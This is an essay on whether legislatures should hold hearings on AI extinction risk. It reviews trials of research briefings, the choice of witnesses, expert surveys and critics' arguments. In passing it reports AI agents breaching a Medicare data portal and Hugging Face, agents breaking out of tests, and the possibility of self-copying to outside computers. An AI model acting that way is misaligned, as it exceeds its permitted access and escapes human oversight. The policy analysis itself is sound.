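The only large trial of this kind in the US Congress tested a longer relationship with researchers rather than a single meeting. Crowley, Scott and colleagues randomly divided 96 congressional offices into two groups (*Lawmakers' Use of Scientific Evidence Can Be Improved*, 2021). In one group, a policy associate asked each office what it needed to know about children and families, then matched it with a team of researchers who could meet staff, write fact sheets or review a draft bill. The other group received research-based material that was already public.

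Over six months, the offices introduced 405 bills on children and families, 108 of which mentioned research in some way. Offices with researchers were about 23% more likely than the others to introduce at least one bill that mentioned research. They were no more likely to introduce bills on children and families in general, so the researchers seem to have changed how the offices wrote bills rather than how many they wrote.

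However, a bill could count as using research just by calling for more studies. The trial did not measure whether the bills were better, won more votes or became law. A similar programme on AI could score well by producing more bills that ask for AI safety research, which Congress already finds easy to support. Staff in the matched offices valued research 7% more for understanding an issue, but no more for making a specific decision or defending a position.

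Akerlof, Lemos and colleagues (2024), in *Science communication poses barriers in Congress for evidence-based policymaking*, studied how science fellows and the legislative staff they work with use research in Congress. They found that congressional offices most often use research to support positions they already hold. This fits Zelizer's finding that briefings mostly moved likely supporters. A briefing on AI risk may therefore do more to give already worried senators supporting evidence than to persuade others.

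### The mayors of Brazil

*How Research Affects Policy* (Hjort, Moreira and colleagues, 2021) tested whether giving mayors information led their towns to put a policy into effect. At a convention in Brasília, the researchers invited the mayors of 881 randomly chosen towns to a 45-minute session on reminder letters to taxpayers. A presenter explained the letters' contents and how much they had improved tax payment in earlier experiments. The researchers did not invite the mayors of another 937 towns at the convention.

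Of the invited mayors, 38% attended the session. Between 15 and 24 months later, the researchers asked officials in both groups of towns whether they were sending the letters. About 32% of the towns in the comparison group were. Attending raised the chance that a town sent the letters by 10 percentage points, or about 33 extra towns for the roughly 330 mayors who attended. The average effect of an invitation was under 4 points because most invited mayors did not attend.

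This is about twice the effect of Zelizer's briefings, on a much more meaningful outcome. But a mayor who likes the idea can have the letters sent, whereas a legislator has to persuade a majority. The session may also have worked partly by reminding mayors that unpaid tax was a problem. Hjort and colleagues acknowledge this possibility, though they found no increase in the use of another common policy for getting people to pay.

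In another experiment, 764 Brazilian officials, mostly mayors, estimated how much a programme for young children would improve test scores in their own town. They could then buy the result of a study with lottery tickets they had received for taking part. On average, officials gave up tickets worth about $36, and those who saw a result moved their estimates towards it. They gave more weight to larger studies, but didn't seem to care whether a study came from the United States or a poorer country more like Brazil.

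About a quarter of the officials did not change their estimate at all. On average, the officials didn't favour results that matched their earlier views, and they didn't treat good news differently from bad. That is reassuring, but the researchers measured these changes within minutes, and nobody was lobbying the officials to ignore the result. Hjort and colleagues cite several other studies in which civil servants, aid workers and other policy professionals also changed their beliefs substantially when they saw evidence, so these officials were not unusually open-minded.

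### Who gets heard at hearings

Researchers cannot easily assign hearings at random, so the evidence on hearings is weaker. It shows whom committees listen to and how members behave, but not what members would have decided without the hearing.

Ban, Park and You, in *How Are Politicians Informed*, compiled records of 74,082 congressional hearings between 1960 and 2018, with 755,540 witnesses. Government officials made up about 25% of the witnesses, companies 9%, and think tanks and universities together 8%. They estimated how much analysis each kind of witness offered by counting words in House transcripts that tend to accompany reasoning and evidence. Officials and researchers had the highest share of such words, while ordinary citizens and religious groups had the lowest. The gap is modest, about 32 words in an average testimony of some 1,900 words. The measure also doesn't distinguish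 sound analysis from confident but mistaken analysis that uses the same vocabulary.

Committees that don't have a bill in front of them invite more officials, researchers and companies to testify. Committees that do have one invite more people in total, and more of them come from unions, trade associations and membership groups, who can tell the committee which voters will object. A committee that wants to learn about existential risk should therefore probably hold its hearing before it has a bill to defend.

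Party politics also affects who testifies. When the president and the House majority belong to different parties, the share of witnesses who are officials falls by 2.6 percentage points, and the share from think tanks and universities rises by about 2 points. If the pattern holds for AI, a House controlled by the party opposing the president would hear slightly more from academics and slightly less from the government's own AI testers.

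Ban and colleagues found that after Congress's Office of Technology Assessment closed in 1995, the share of witnesses from think tanks and universities fell by at least 24% in the two House committees that had used the office most, compared with other committees. The office's staff had helped those committees find researchers and make sense of their disagreements. Two committees are a small sample, and Congress also cut committee staff that year, but the result suggests that in-house experts help a legislature make use of outside ones.

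### Questions and speeches

Expert witnesses are of little use if members spend their five minutes of questioning on a speech. Park (2023), in *Electoral rewards for political grandstanding*, scored members' statements at House hearings between 1997 and 2016 by how strongly they conveyed a political message. Members who grandstanded more than in the previous Congress tended to gain vote share, according to Roll Call's *Why is Congress grandstanding* (2021). A senator who lectures a chief executive about AI instead of asking what the company's tests found may be improving their chances of re-election.

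Lewallen, Park and Theriault (2024), in *Grandstanding in congressional hearings is not just about winning elections*, found more grandstanding at hearings about problems than at hearings about solutions or how to carry them out. The minority party did more of it, and media coverage could encourage it. A hearing on whether AI might kill everyone is about a problem and is very likely to attract media coverage.

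This complicates the advice to hold hearings before there is a bill, because early hearings often focus on the problem. A committee could address this by comparing several solutions before its chair has backed one. For example, it could ask witnesses whether licensing or compulsory testing would have prevented the July 2026 breach. Members would still learn about the risk, because witnesses would have to describe what might go wrong to explain what a test is for.

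### How often governments follow select committees

In Britain, researchers can at least count how many of a committee's recommendations the government accepts. Meghan Benton and Meg Russell of the Constitution Unit at University College London studied seven select committees, with help from parliamentary staff and more than 50 interviews. The Nuffield Foundation reports their estimate that Commons select committees made about 19,000 recommendations to central government between 1997 and 2010. Governments accepted about 40% of the recommendations in the study and carried out a similar share. Recommendations for major changes succeeded less often, but about a third still did.

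These figures don't show that committees caused the government to do 40% of what they asked, because a committee can recommend something ministers already planned to do. About 40% of recommendations asked for little or no change in policy, and only around 20% concerned the government's flagship policies. A binding law on frontier AI would be a major change affecting some of the world's richest companies, so even a one-in-three chance of adoption may be optimistic.

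Counting recommendations can also miss some of a committee's influence. A later study by the Institute for Government, a British think tank, drew on more than 40 interviews about the defence committee, the home affairs committee and a special commission on banking. It advised committees to put more effort into "softer" kinds of influence. For example, a department might prepare better because it expects hard questions, and no published reply would show this.

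### How far does this carry over to existential risk?

The experiments mostly dealt with policies that were inexpensive and drew little opposition. Six of the sixteen bills in Zelizer's study reached the House floor, and only one of those got any votes against it. Reminder letters bring in money for the mayors who send them. By contrast, a law that delays the release of a frontier model could cost a lab a lot of money, and the lab would lobby against it. Hjort and colleagues leave open whether information would persuade mayors to adopt an effective but expensive policy.

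Existential risk also lacks the kind of evidence that persuaded the Brazilian officials. They trusted large studies more than small ones, but there are no cases of superintelligence to study. A briefer can describe laboratory tests, incidents such as the July breach, and arguments about what more capable systems might do. The evidence from tests and incidents is fairly solid, but experts dispute the arguments that link it to extinction.

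Briefings will therefore probably do more for measures that respond to something people have already seen, such as a duty to report incidents, than for a ban on superintelligence. About 70 British parliamentarians backed a ban in September 2026, which is a reason to doubt this, though briefings were far from the only influence on them.

A briefing may have more effect when the subject is unfamiliar. The legislature Zelizer studied had no veterans' committee, and none of the state's 579 registered lobbyists represented veterans, so a short briefing could tell legislators much that they would not otherwise have heard. Extinction from AI was similarly unfamiliar at Westminster in 2024, but it no longer is, and in Washington the president has called the idea a hoax. Camp and colleagues note that legislators hear from party leaders, journalists, voters and lobbyists, and that these can't all have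 a large effect on the same vote. A first briefing in 2024 probably changed more minds than the same briefing would now.

The dispute among experts also makes it harder to define success. Zelizer's critical briefings reduced support for a flawed bill, as they should have. Similarly, a fair briefing on AI might leave some legislators more doubtful about a ban or a licensing scheme, and an organiser who counts only signatures would wrongly record that as a failure.

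In at least one experiment on AI, Daniel Schiff and Kaylyn Jackson Schiff worked with a think tank to email US state legislators about AI policy. Some of the emails told a story, while others offered expert information. Both kinds got more legislators to engage, for example by clicking on a link, and the stories did about as well as the expert information. The emails covered AI policy in general rather than extinction, and legislators who clicked on a link weren't committing to any policy. But the result is a reason to doubt that the best evidence will get the most attention, which matters here because stories about AI taking over are easy to tell.

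A legislature could run its own trial of briefings on existential risk. Britain's Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology could invite a random half of the 650 MPs to a session on loss of control, with a sceptic among the speakers, and invite the rest three months later. Before the second session, it could compare which amendments the two groups had signed. If 7% of the uninvited MPs supported a measure and the invitations raised that by 5 points, the difference would be just large enough to distinguish from chance. If only 38% of the invited MPs came, as in Brasília, an effect of 5 points on those who attended would shrink to about 2 across the whole invited group, which would probably be too small to detect. Zelizer's design works better with small samples. The office could prepare short briefings on a dozen AI proposals, give each MP who accepts a meeting a random four, and see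 which proposals they go on to support.

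## Who should testify?

In the experiment by Camp and colleagues, legislators responded to a neutral staffer's briefing on veterans' bills but not to a campaigner's. The experiment was small, but it gives a committee some reason to choose its witnesses on extinction carefully. The committee should ask what each witness knows that others don't, what they stand to gain, and whether anyone can hold them to what they say. No kind of witness does well on all three, partly because the people who know most about frontier AI usually earn their living from it.

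### Lab chief executives

A lab's chief executive can find out what its unreleased models can do, what went wrong in testing and which safety staff objected, while hardly anyone outside the company can. But chief executives have more to lose from strict rules than almost any other witness, and it is hard to hold them to what they say about policy.

In May 2023 Sam Altman asked the Senate for a licensing agency. *Sam Altman tells Congress to fund AI testing* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that in June 2026 he returned to Washington and urged Congress to reject proposals that would require developers to get federal approval before a public launch. He wanted more money for testing at the Commerce Department and more government scientists who understand cybersecurity, biological weapons and national security. Days earlier, President Trump had signed an executive order asking companies to let the government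 test their models for up to 30 days before full release, though companies can refuse. Altman's plan would make the government better at spotting dangerous models but give it no new power to keep them off the market.

Altman may have changed his mind for good reasons, and he had already asked for testing in 2023. But he dropped the part that would have constrained OpenAI. He made the original request on television, while Stanciuc's account of the later one relies on people familiar with Altman's message.

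Altman's 2023 testimony did very little to commit him to a position. The ban on false statements covers facts, and a witness who supports licensing one year and opposes it three years later hasn't lied. The testimony was still useful as a record, since anyone can compare the two positions. Senators could have got more from him by asking what OpenAI would do without a law. For example, they could have asked whether it would hold back a model until an outside tester had finished, and whether Altman would write to the committee if it ever didn't. If he had said yes, later committees would have had something specific to check.

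Altman's shift also weakens a popular explanation of his first position, that big labs want licences to keep out smaller competitors. If that was OpenAI's motive, the company has stopped acting on it. But the new position could also be self-interested, because fewer rules save money. Since self-interest could explain either position, it doesn't help a committee decide which one is right.

Chief executives make better witnesses on facts. On 3 December 2026 Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, testified under oath to the Senate Banking Committee. He and Nvidia had long denied that anyone was smuggling its most advanced chips into China, but he now said, "I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it." He had never acknowledged this in public before, according to NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026).

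Huang also gave the senators dates and other details that investigators can check against documents. He said he had learned in 2024 that the US government was investigating whether Megaspeed, a customer based in Singapore, was diverting chips to China. Nvidia later found that Megaspeed didn't want it to look at some of the chips in Megaspeed's data centres, and it stopped selling to the company in June 2025. Megaspeed has denied wrongdoing. The committee's chair, Tim Scott, said he would demand that Nvidia preserve all its records on the matter (Hendrix (2026), in *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*).

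Huang (2026) was more guarded in his prepared text, *Statement of Jensen Huang*, which offers only a "belief" that Nvidia never supplied restricted chips to a buyer it thought was passing them on to China. This would be very hard to prove false because it is a claim about what Huang believes Nvidia thought.

The senators had advantages that committees on existential risk have mostly lacked, and these would have made a flat denial from Huang risky. Members of both parties pressed him for about three hours, and journalists had already reported on the smuggling. House members had also questioned him behind closed doors for more than 11 hours two days earlier, according to *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (Mollman, 2026).

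Even so, Huang conceded something that had become hard to deny, and *After Jensen Huang's Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (McGuire, 2026) examines what he left unanswered. A committee could question the head of a lab in the same way about how often the lab's agents have broken out of a test, but it would need some evidence of its own before the hearing.

Jacob Coxon, the researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, gives another reason not to rely on chief executives. In a post that Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) reproduces, he wrote that many executives and senior researchers "couch their phrasing in the press to sound sensible" but express fear elsewhere. If this one person's account is accurate, a committee will hear a milder warning from a lab's leaders than from staff below them.

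### How AI companies influence policy

Policymakers who know they lack expertise turn to the people who have it. In AI, these are often dominant companies with an interest in the outcome, as *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) points out. The usual fear is regulatory capture, which Wei, Ezell and colleagues define in *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* as a policy that goes against the public interest and results from industry influence on policymakers. Under this definition, a chief executive who persuades a committee to adopt a good rule has not captured the committee.

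In January and February 2024, the researchers interviewed 17 AI policy experts, none of whom then worked for a company developing general-purpose AI. They asked how the industry gets the policies it wants. Experts brought up agenda-setting, or influence over which problems policymakers discuss, in 15 of the interviews. They mentioned direct advocacy in 13, influence over academics in ten, the management of information in nine, and policymakers' deference to people with high status in seven. A hearing centered on the head of a famous lab gives the company several of these means of influence at once.

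Most of the experts worried that capture would lead to weak rules or none, rather than heavy rules that shut out competitors. Altman's advice in June 2026 is much closer to what they feared than his testimony in 2023 was. But most also thought industry had not yet captured American AI policy, and Wei and colleagues warn against declaring that it has. The interviews show what a small group of informed people believed about influence, which is hard to measure directly.

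In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) are much more alarmed and see a threat to the rule of law. The University of Edinburgh's *Study maps how 'Big AI' influences AI laws and oversight* reports that they searched news articles about large AI events for signs of capture and identified 27 patterns, and it compares the companies' methods to those of the tobacco, drug and oil industries. News coverage is a reasonable place to look for tactics but a poor guide to how well they work.

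Leach (2026), in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, looked for signs of influence in what people said at six Senate hearings on AI in 2023 and 2024, including those with Altman and Amodei. Leach argues that the witnesses "overwhelmingly represent the technology industry" and that senators adopted its outlook. The first claim is too strong, because in Leach's own table only eight of the 21 witnesses are listed as solely from the technology industry, and Yoshua Bengio is listed as partly from industry.

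The evidence for the second claim is mixed. Leach quotes Senator Cory Booker and an Nvidia executive both using the image of AI as a genie out of its bottle, but Booker used it at the first hearing and the executive at the third, so Booker can't have picked it up from that testimony. A better example is Altman's testimony that AI might one day help to cure cancer, though current systems couldn't. At the next hearing, Senator Blumenthal listed curing cancer among AI's "enormously productive uses". Grand claims also came from outside industry. Stuart Russell, who was there to warn about extinction, valued success in building AGI at $14 quadrillion or more.

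Companies may also bring less evidence than their expertise suggests. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) examines 2,664 public comments on 40 federal proposals and requests for information about AI. For comments of the same length, businesses supplied less evidence than other groups, while universities, government bodies and civil society groups cited more research and law. These comments went to agencies rather than legislatures, and a count of citations doesn't measure their quality. Still, the result suggests that a committee could get published research from academics and use its time with companies to ask for unpublished results.

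### Current and former employees

Employees can tell a committee what a chief executive leaves out, as William Saunders did when he testified about OpenAI's weak security. Some current employees now speak openly too. Neel Nanda, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, puts the chance that AI leads to human extinction at 10% or more and calls that "ridiculously high", according to The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*.

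It is awkward to say this about your own employer's industry, which is a good reason to think Nanda means it, but that doesn't make the figure right. Employees know what happened in a test or a meeting, but working at a lab doesn't give them special knowledge of whether humanity will survive. Colleagues also influence each other, so three people from one company who give the same estimate are not three independent sources. Former employees are freer to talk, but a committee should ask whether they still own shares in the lab or run an organisation whose donors worry about AI.

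Speaking up can also be risky. On 9 October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) links them to the investigation of the Hugging Face breach.

OpenAI and the three safety researchers it fired disagree about the reason. Chan (2026), in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, reports that OpenAI accused the researchers of a "breach of trust" and of violating clear policies on handling sensitive information. It insisted that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", but gave no details. Korbak said the company had told him the problem was how he communicated with METR, the non-profit OpenAI had brought in to investigate the breach, and that talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working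 with other companies to ensure that AI models can still be monitored, and the researchers wrote in an open letter that he had removed sensitive details before sharing material. Balesni believes OpenAI fired the three for putting safety above its short-term interests.

Outsiders can't tell who is right. A lab has secrets worth protecting, such as information that would help someone steal a model, and an employee with good intentions can still break a sensible rule. But the researchers also feared that the way OpenAI talked about the dismissals had discouraged others from speaking freely. That could be true whichever account is correct. An engineer deciding whether to answer a Senate committee's email doesn't know exactly what the three did, so the safest course is to say nothing.

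California's SB 53, a frontier AI safety law that took effect in January 2026, protects some of these people. If an employee whose job is to manage serious safety risks reports a breach of SB 53, or a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, the developer may not punish them for it. Large developers must also let these employees report concerns anonymously inside the company.

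SB 53 protects reports to the state's attorney general, to a federal authority and to certain colleagues. It doesn't list outside evaluators such as METR, so it might not help Korbak even if his account is correct. It doesn't list legislative committees either. Congress may count as a federal authority, but an employee would want to be sure of that before risking their job. Until Congress passes a clearer law, a committee can make it easier to testify by taking a private deposition or by subpoenaing a willing witness, who can then say that they had no choice.

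### Evaluators and government testers

Independent evaluators such as METR and Apollo Research are probably the best witnesses on what frontier models do. They examine models directly, often from more than one lab, and don't sell models of their own. They also publish much of their work, so other experts can check it.

Evaluators' weakness as witnesses is that they depend on the labs for access. A lab decides what an evaluator may see and for how long, and it may deny further access to one who embarrasses it. METR did publish a detailed report on the Hugging Face breach, which is reassuring. A committee should still ask what the lab refused to show, whether the lab could change the report before publication, and whether any agreement limits what the witness can say. Evaluators are less useful on the probability of extinction. Many probably chose the work because they were already worried,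 so they are not a neutral sample of expert opinion.

Government institutes can combine test results with secret intelligence, and they don't profit from selling models. But their staff answer to ministers or a president, who may want AI to drive growth. British civil servants give evidence on behalf of their ministers, so they can't easily criticise government policy. They can still answer narrower questions, such as which models they tested before release, how many days they had and what the company withheld. American senators could also ask the Commerce Department's testers about Altman's proposal, especially what they could do if a company released a model they had found dangerous.

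### Academics who warn and academics who doubt

Academics know the published research and can explain it without a company's permission, but few have seen a lab's internal results. They usually have less money at stake than executives, but they have reputations to defend, and some have other interests. Max Tegmark leads a campaigning organisation, and Bengio founded a safety non-profit. Yann LeCun, perhaps the best-known doubter of existential risk, spent many years leading AI research at Meta.

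It is hard to hold either group to its predictions, because nobody would survive to confirm the extinction Russell warns about, and no number of years without a catastrophe would prove LeCun right. A committee can partly solve this by asking witnesses for predictions about the next two years, such as whether an AI agent will copy itself to outside computers and stay there for a month.

Some doubters have no commercial interest, but committees have rarely invited them. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI is a "normal" technology. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, thinks the best-known survey on extinction relies too much on the worriers' assumptions.

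A witness who doubts the risk should know the case for worrying. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey of AI experts, found that many had little exposure to the basic ideas of AI safety, and that those who knew least about them were the least concerned. Perhaps people start to worry once they understand the arguments, or perhaps only people who are already worried read them. Either way, legislators will learn more from a doubter who can explain how loss of control is supposed to happen and say which step fails.

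### People who work on present harms

Experts on discrimination, deepfakes or chatbots that harm children can cite many documented cases, which the other witnesses mostly can't. Members can check their claims against court records and talk to the people affected. Many of these experts also know from experience how companies respond when someone reports a problem. But they have an interest in the outcome, because their issues compete with extinction risk for funding and attention.

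Evidence from experts on AI's current harms has little bearing on whether an AI could escape human control. It is therefore a mistake to invite such an expert as the opponent of someone who warns about extinction. One may say that AI is hurting people now and the other that it could kill everyone later, and both can be right. Members would think they had heard a debate about extinction when nobody had argued that it was unlikely. These witnesses would be more useful in a session on remedies. Rules requiring incident reports and access for outside testers could help with both kinds of harm, and people who have spent years dealing with technology companies know how such rules fail.

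### How a panel can misstate expert opinion

The most familiar mistake is false balance. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists well-known people's estimates of the risk, with LeCun below 0.01% and Roman Yampolskiy at 99.9%. If a committee invited only these two, viewers might conclude that half of all experts expect disaster and half think the idea is silly, when few researchers hold either view.

A committee can also choose witnesses from only one side, as Sanders did in April and September 2026. This can happen without any intention to mislead, because the people who turn up to talk about extinction are not typical. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that people who attended a Harvard event on the subject put the risk of extinction or something similar at about 50% on average before it began. AI researchers asked a similar question gave an average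 of 16.2% and a median of 5%.

Those researchers had answered the 2023 survey by Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024). The organisers wrote to about 20,000 people who had published at six leading AI venues, and about 15% took part. In its *FAQ*, AI Impacts, the group behind the survey, argues that worried people did not distort the result, because the invitation didn't mention risk and nearly everyone who began the survey finished it. Respondents who had barely thought about smarter-than-human machines also gave a median of 5%. But Dietterich read the questions and declined to take part, according to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. If many others did the same, the survey overstated researchers' concern.

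O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), in *What are AI researchers worried about?*, asked a different question and got a seemingly very different answer. They analysed responses from 4,260 researchers in June and July 2024. Asked what one thing worried them most about AI, only 3% named existential risk and another 4% named alignment and control. The most common answer was malicious use by people, at about 11%. The paper gives a response rate of 7.6%, but this seems to count everyone who started the survey. The 4,260 researchers in the analysis were only 4.3% of the 99,516 people invited.

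The two surveys are compatible, because a researcher can think there is a 5% chance that AI ends humanity and still worry more about the fraud it makes possible today. Both are old by the standards of the field and predate the breach of Hugging Face. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, November 2026) reported that more than half of the researchers in a new survey favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. Concern may have grown, though researchers can favour a slowdown without expecting extinction.

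### A representative panel of four

The 2023 survey gives a rough idea of what a fair panel would look like. In it, 38–51% of the researchers put the chance of an outcome as bad as extinction at 10% or more, so a random panel of four would include 1.5 to 2 such people on average. The mean estimate was also much higher than the median because a minority gave very high figures.

Four witnesses who put the risk at 55%, 10%, 1% and almost zero would closely match the survey. Their median would be 5.5% and their average 16.5%, compared with the survey's 5% and 16.2%. David Krueger, who told Sanders's panel that the risk was above 50% if nobody acts, could be the first witness, Geoffrey Hinton the second and LeCun the last. The 1% place would be the hardest to fill, because people who think the risk is small but real seldom write books about it or campaign on it. Staff would probably have to call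 university departments to find one.

Legislatures should choose witnesses for a hearing on extinction by whether they can estimate the danger, not by what worries them most. A committee on asteroid impacts would likewise want astronomers who could estimate the danger, whether or not asteroids were their main worry. Legislatures should therefore not base the panel on the survey by O'Donovan and colleagues, which recorded respondents' main worries. At most 7% named existential risk or control, so about three in four random panels of four respondents would include nobody who did.

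Before the hearing, the chair should ask all four witnesses to submit their estimates in writing, along with the outcome each estimate refers to and their main reason for it. Otherwise, one witness may mean human extinction and another a permanent loss of human power to machines. With the written answers in hand, members could spend their time on the reasons, which are more informative than the numbers.

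None of the four seats should go to the head of a lab. A committee could hear the researchers first, then the evaluators and government testers, and question the companies last, much as British committees often do with ministers. By then members would know what the evaluators had found, and a chief executive would have to respond to it.

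## What are the strongest arguments for and against?

The case for holding a hearing depends on more than finding the right witnesses, because even a hearing with excellent witnesses takes time that a committee could spend on something else and could lead to a worse law.

### Who should decide?

The simplest argument in favour is democratic. The heads of the best-known labs have said that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. If a company wanted to build a nuclear power station next to a city, people would expect their representatives to ask questions first, whatever the company thought of its own safety record. The Existential Risk Observatory adds that nobody should assume the public wants superintelligence, and that ordinary citizens can't see how the labs plan to control it.

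Cremer and Kemp reject much of the usual thinking about existential risk, but they agree that the people who would bear a risk to humanity should have a say in whether to take it. American voters also seem interested. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports that 70% of 1,001 voters in a July 2023 YouGov poll agreed with the statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. But respondents gave up nothing by agreeing, so the poll is better evidence that voters want somebody to look into the risk than that they would make sacrifices to reduce it.

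Hearings are also only weakly democratic, because the committee picks the witnesses and the public can only watch. Cremer and Kemp prefer citizens' assemblies, and they object to a like-minded group of experts trying to influence powerful people directly. Their criticism applies more to private briefings than to public hearings, where voters can at least hear what experts tell their representatives.

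### What the labs know first

Labs usually learn about an incident before governments do. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent breached an Australian Medicare data portal, but the government didn't hear about it until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The prime minister called the direct effects minor, but for about three months the government couldn't judge how serious the breach was because it didn't know about it.

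Questioning can narrow this gap, but only if members think of the right question and the company already knows the answer. Suppose a committee had asked Altman under oath in July whether OpenAI's agents had got into any government's computers. If he knew about the Medicare portal by then, he would have had to admit it, refuse to answer or lie. A legal duty to report incidents would be more reliable, because it wouldn't depend on members asking the right question. Hearings are still a good place to work out what that duty should cover.

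### Finding out that colleagues are worried

A legislator who privately fears extinction from AI may keep quiet to avoid sounding eccentric. If many legislators do this, each of them will think they are alone. Private briefings don't fix this, because legislators don't learn what their colleagues think. At a public hearing, members can see which colleagues take the subject seriously, and they know that everyone else has seen it too. ControlAI's published list of supporters also makes concerned colleagues visible, which may help explain how its campaign spread among parliamentarians.

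Something like this happened in September 2026, when Jacob Coxon, the researcher who resigned from Anthropic, posted his warning on a Tuesday. *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (Solender, 2026) reported that by Friday dozens of members of Congress had called for urgent action. They can't all have studied AI in three days. Some were probably worried already and spoke up because others were.

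However, Coxon's post had more than 150 million views, and hardly any hearing gets an audience that large. Sanders overlooked the Senate's own 2023 hearing on existential risk, so even other senators may not learn from a hearing who is worried.

### Preparing before a crisis

Legislators who have to act quickly after a disaster will use whatever ideas are available. Cremer and Kemp point out that the United States adopted the Patriot Act, which greatly expanded the government's security powers, 45 days after the attacks of 11 September 2001. If Congress had never studied AI, it would have to respond to a disaster with whatever draft was ready, which might well come from a lab or a campaign group.

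Another argument for starting early applies even if no disaster comes. Leach quotes the political theorist Langdon Winner, who argued that society has the most freedom to shape a technology when it first appears, before investment and habit make early choices hard to reverse.

Preparation goes out of date, though. A committee that in 2026 still relied on what Stuart Russell had told the Lords about AI's inability to plan would have been badly wrong. Preparation also achieves little if a legislature's leaders won't make time for a bill. When Coxon resigned, the House was due to meet for only four more days before the November elections. Blumenthal and Hawley's bill was ready but didn't get a vote.

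### Is the risk too speculative?

President Trump told reporters on 10 September 2026 that he had no concerns about AI causing human extinction and was more worried about losing to China, according to Constantin. Four days later he wrote that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president, and that the government already has "tremendous criminal and regulatory powers" over AI companies (Edelson, 2026, *Battle over AI escalates and Trump attacks those demanding restrictions*). Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, warned against getting caught in a "doom loop" and thought the free market, cooperation within the industry and engagement with the government could deal with the potential harms (Claims Journal, 2026, *Top Pentagon Official Rejects Anthropic Researcher's AI Warning*).

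Sceptical researchers have a better version of this argument. Nobody has built a superintelligence, and experts dispute nearly every step between today's models and human extinction. A committee that spends its time on a scenario with so many disputed steps may be studying something that will never happen.

This is a good reason not to rush a drastic law, but it is a poor objection to a hearing, which members can use to find out which steps are weak. They could start with the officials' claims. Trump says the government has enough power over the companies, so a committee could ask which power would let the government stop a lab from training a dangerous model. It could also ask Michael how the free market would prevent a catastrophe, since a lab that risks everyone's lives keeps the profit if it succeeds but bears only a tiny part of the loss if it fails.

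Michael also had a professional interest in the subject. He had helped lead the Pentagon's failed negotiations with Anthropic. Anthropic wanted extra safeguards on military use of its AI, while the Pentagon wanted to use AI software "in an unconstrained way" for anything lawful. This interest doesn't make him wrong, just as owning shares in a lab wouldn't. If engagement with the government is part of his solution, testifying to Congress would be a reasonable way to do it.

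### Is it marketing?

Some critics think that talk of extinction helps AI companies. When a chief executive warns that a product might destroy the world, the warning also implies that the product is extraordinarily powerful and makes the executive look responsible. In September 2026, Altman, Amodei and Elon Musk all called for AI development to slow down. Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, asked whether this was more hype to attract investment, and pointed out that the people who profit from AI will probably also profit from spending on AI safety.

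Coxon's case doesn't fit this theory well. He gave up money to issue the warning, leaving Anthropic two months before his shares would have vested, according to *The AI extinction warning that split Silicon Valley* (Constantin, 2026). Lennard also acknowledges that AI stocks fell that week, which would be an unexpected result of a marketing campaign, although share prices fall for many reasons. Samuel Marks, another Anthropic researcher, wrote that senior staff at AI developers generally worry more than junior ones. They may worry more because they know more, but they also usually own more shares, so this doesn't settle the question.

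*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025), a philosophical analysis, offers a simpler explanation for why alarm and investment rose together. ChatGPT attracted investors, and the faster development that followed made people more worried.

Critics argue that AI executives warn of existential risk to market their products. This is a strong objection to a friendly session in which a chief executive describes how powerful the product is and nobody asks for the test results. But even if the critics are right about the executives' motives, a committee can respond by questioning them harder.

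### Did the labs get the rules they asked for?

If the labs hoped their warnings would bring new rules, they did badly in Washington. Amodei called for a slowdown on 12–13 September. Edelson reported that on Monday 14 September Trump accused Amodei of pretending to be a "perfect little angel" and described opposition to AI and data centres as a "sick conspiracy". Bipartisan talks already under way in the Senate stalled later that month, and no federal law had followed by early December.

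California enacted a law that sets rules for independent auditors of AI products, and OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, supported it (The Korea Daily's *AI extinction risk* (2026)). But the law was in place by 10 September, two days after Coxon's post and before Amodei's appeal, so legislators must have written it earlier, and that month's warnings did not help OpenAI get it.

Three of the most famous people in the industry asked for a slowdown and got an insult from the president. This counts against the idea that the labs can get whatever laws they want by frightening legislators. It should also lower expectations of hearings, since one more is unlikely to produce a law by itself.

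### Does it crowd out present harms?

Lennard mainly objects that talk of extinction gives companies a convenient way to avoid discussing the harm AI already does. The warnings of September 2026 came just as opposition to data centres and to AI in classrooms was growing. Biddle (2026), in *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War — and No One Seems to Care*, similarly thinks the technology world was too busy imagining doomsdays to notice a real one that nearly happened. A 2023 editorial in *Nature* called for people to stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), a philosopher's reply, asks why people shouldn't care about both present harms and a future doomsday.

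In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, report three online experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain, run between February and June 2024. They randomly assigned participants to see either no headlines or five news headlines with short introductions, about AI as a threat to humanity, its immediate harms or its benefits. Participants then rated different risks, for instance by how capable AI was of causing them or how serious the effects would be.

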